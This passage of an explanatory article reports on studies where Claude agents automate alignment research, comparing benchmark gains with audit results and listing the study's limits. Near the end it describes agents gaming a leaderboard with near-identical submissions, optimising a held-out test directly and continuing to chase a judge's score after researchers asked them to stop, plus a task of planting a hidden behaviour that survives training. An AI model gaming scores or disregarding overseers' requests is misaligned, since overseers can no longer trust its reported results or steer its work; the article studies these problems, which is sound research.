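In the main experiment, higher benchmark scores did not always lead to better audit results. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from the bottom to the top of the rankings. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10 for bad behaviour, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Almost all the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. The researchers suggest that further gains on the benchmarks may no longer have improved behaviour, that the small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could manage, or that behaviour may have kept improving too slowly to detect with eight audited methods.

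An experiment in which agents could train a model only if an AI judge considered their idea surprising suggests that the problem lies in the benchmarks. On sycophancy, this rule raised the best benchmark score from 23 to 34 per cent, but the new model did worse in the audits than the earlier winner and barely better than the untrained model. On power seeking, the benchmark score stayed at 41 per cent while the audit results improved greatly. Each failure was tested in only one run, so chance could explain part of this. Still, a developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have chosen the sycophancy method that did worse in the audits.

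### A production model

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, could change only the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65 per cent of the safety gap using about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, with its full alignment training, closed 72 per cent.

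This result is much stronger than the half-point gain in April, but the 65 per cent comes from the kind of audit that the agent was optimising, which the main experiment had used as a held-out measure. The comparison also covers only ten failures. Anthropic's full training has other aims, so the result does not mean that 2,400 examples could replace it.

### Failures that no benchmark covers

The main experiment could not detect one important kind of effort diversion, in which fixing one failure makes another worse. Each team worked on one failure, and its score would not have shown whether other failures had worsened. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and cite research in which training a model to answer consistently, a common method, reinforced bad tendencies it already had. The runs on ten problems at once address the risk only for those ten.

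The researchers also accept that their methods may have harmed abilities they did not test, and that benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use. They did not check whether the gains would survive long training on other tasks. If a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, the agents have nothing to optimise. Anthropic gives political bias as an example of something the study did not measure. The researchers dropped "reliably" from the title of another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), and wrote there that the methods "largely" preserved general abilities.

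*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) had argued in May that optimisation leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice, and that AI systems built in similar ways tend to make similar mistakes. Chen and colleagues reply that their study used a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, to decide whether a method worked. This answers only part of the objection, because Claude models designed the methods, checked the code, looked for cheating, and ran and judged the audits, so a blind spot they share could have survived every check.

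Anthropic has released its code, but no independent team appears to have repeated the August study yet. The closest outside evidence comes from similar experiments by Arcadia Impact, a research organisation. Its researchers' LessWrong post, *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, describes teams of four to six Claude agents that submitted a couple of hundred results per run and saw their scores on a shared leaderboard.

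In one run the score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. Closer inspection showed that one agent had concluded the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries to exploit the noise. Another ignored the public test and optimised the held-out one directly, which it could do because the system reported its held-out score after every attempt. In a run where an AI judge graded a blog post, the agents kept resubmitting almost the same text, even after the researchers asked them to stop chasing the score.

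In the most successful run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that later training would not remove. Their first attempts already reached the maximum score, so they had nothing to gain by optimising for it further. They built harder tests of their own and used them to improve their methods. The agents in a second run with the same task did much the same.
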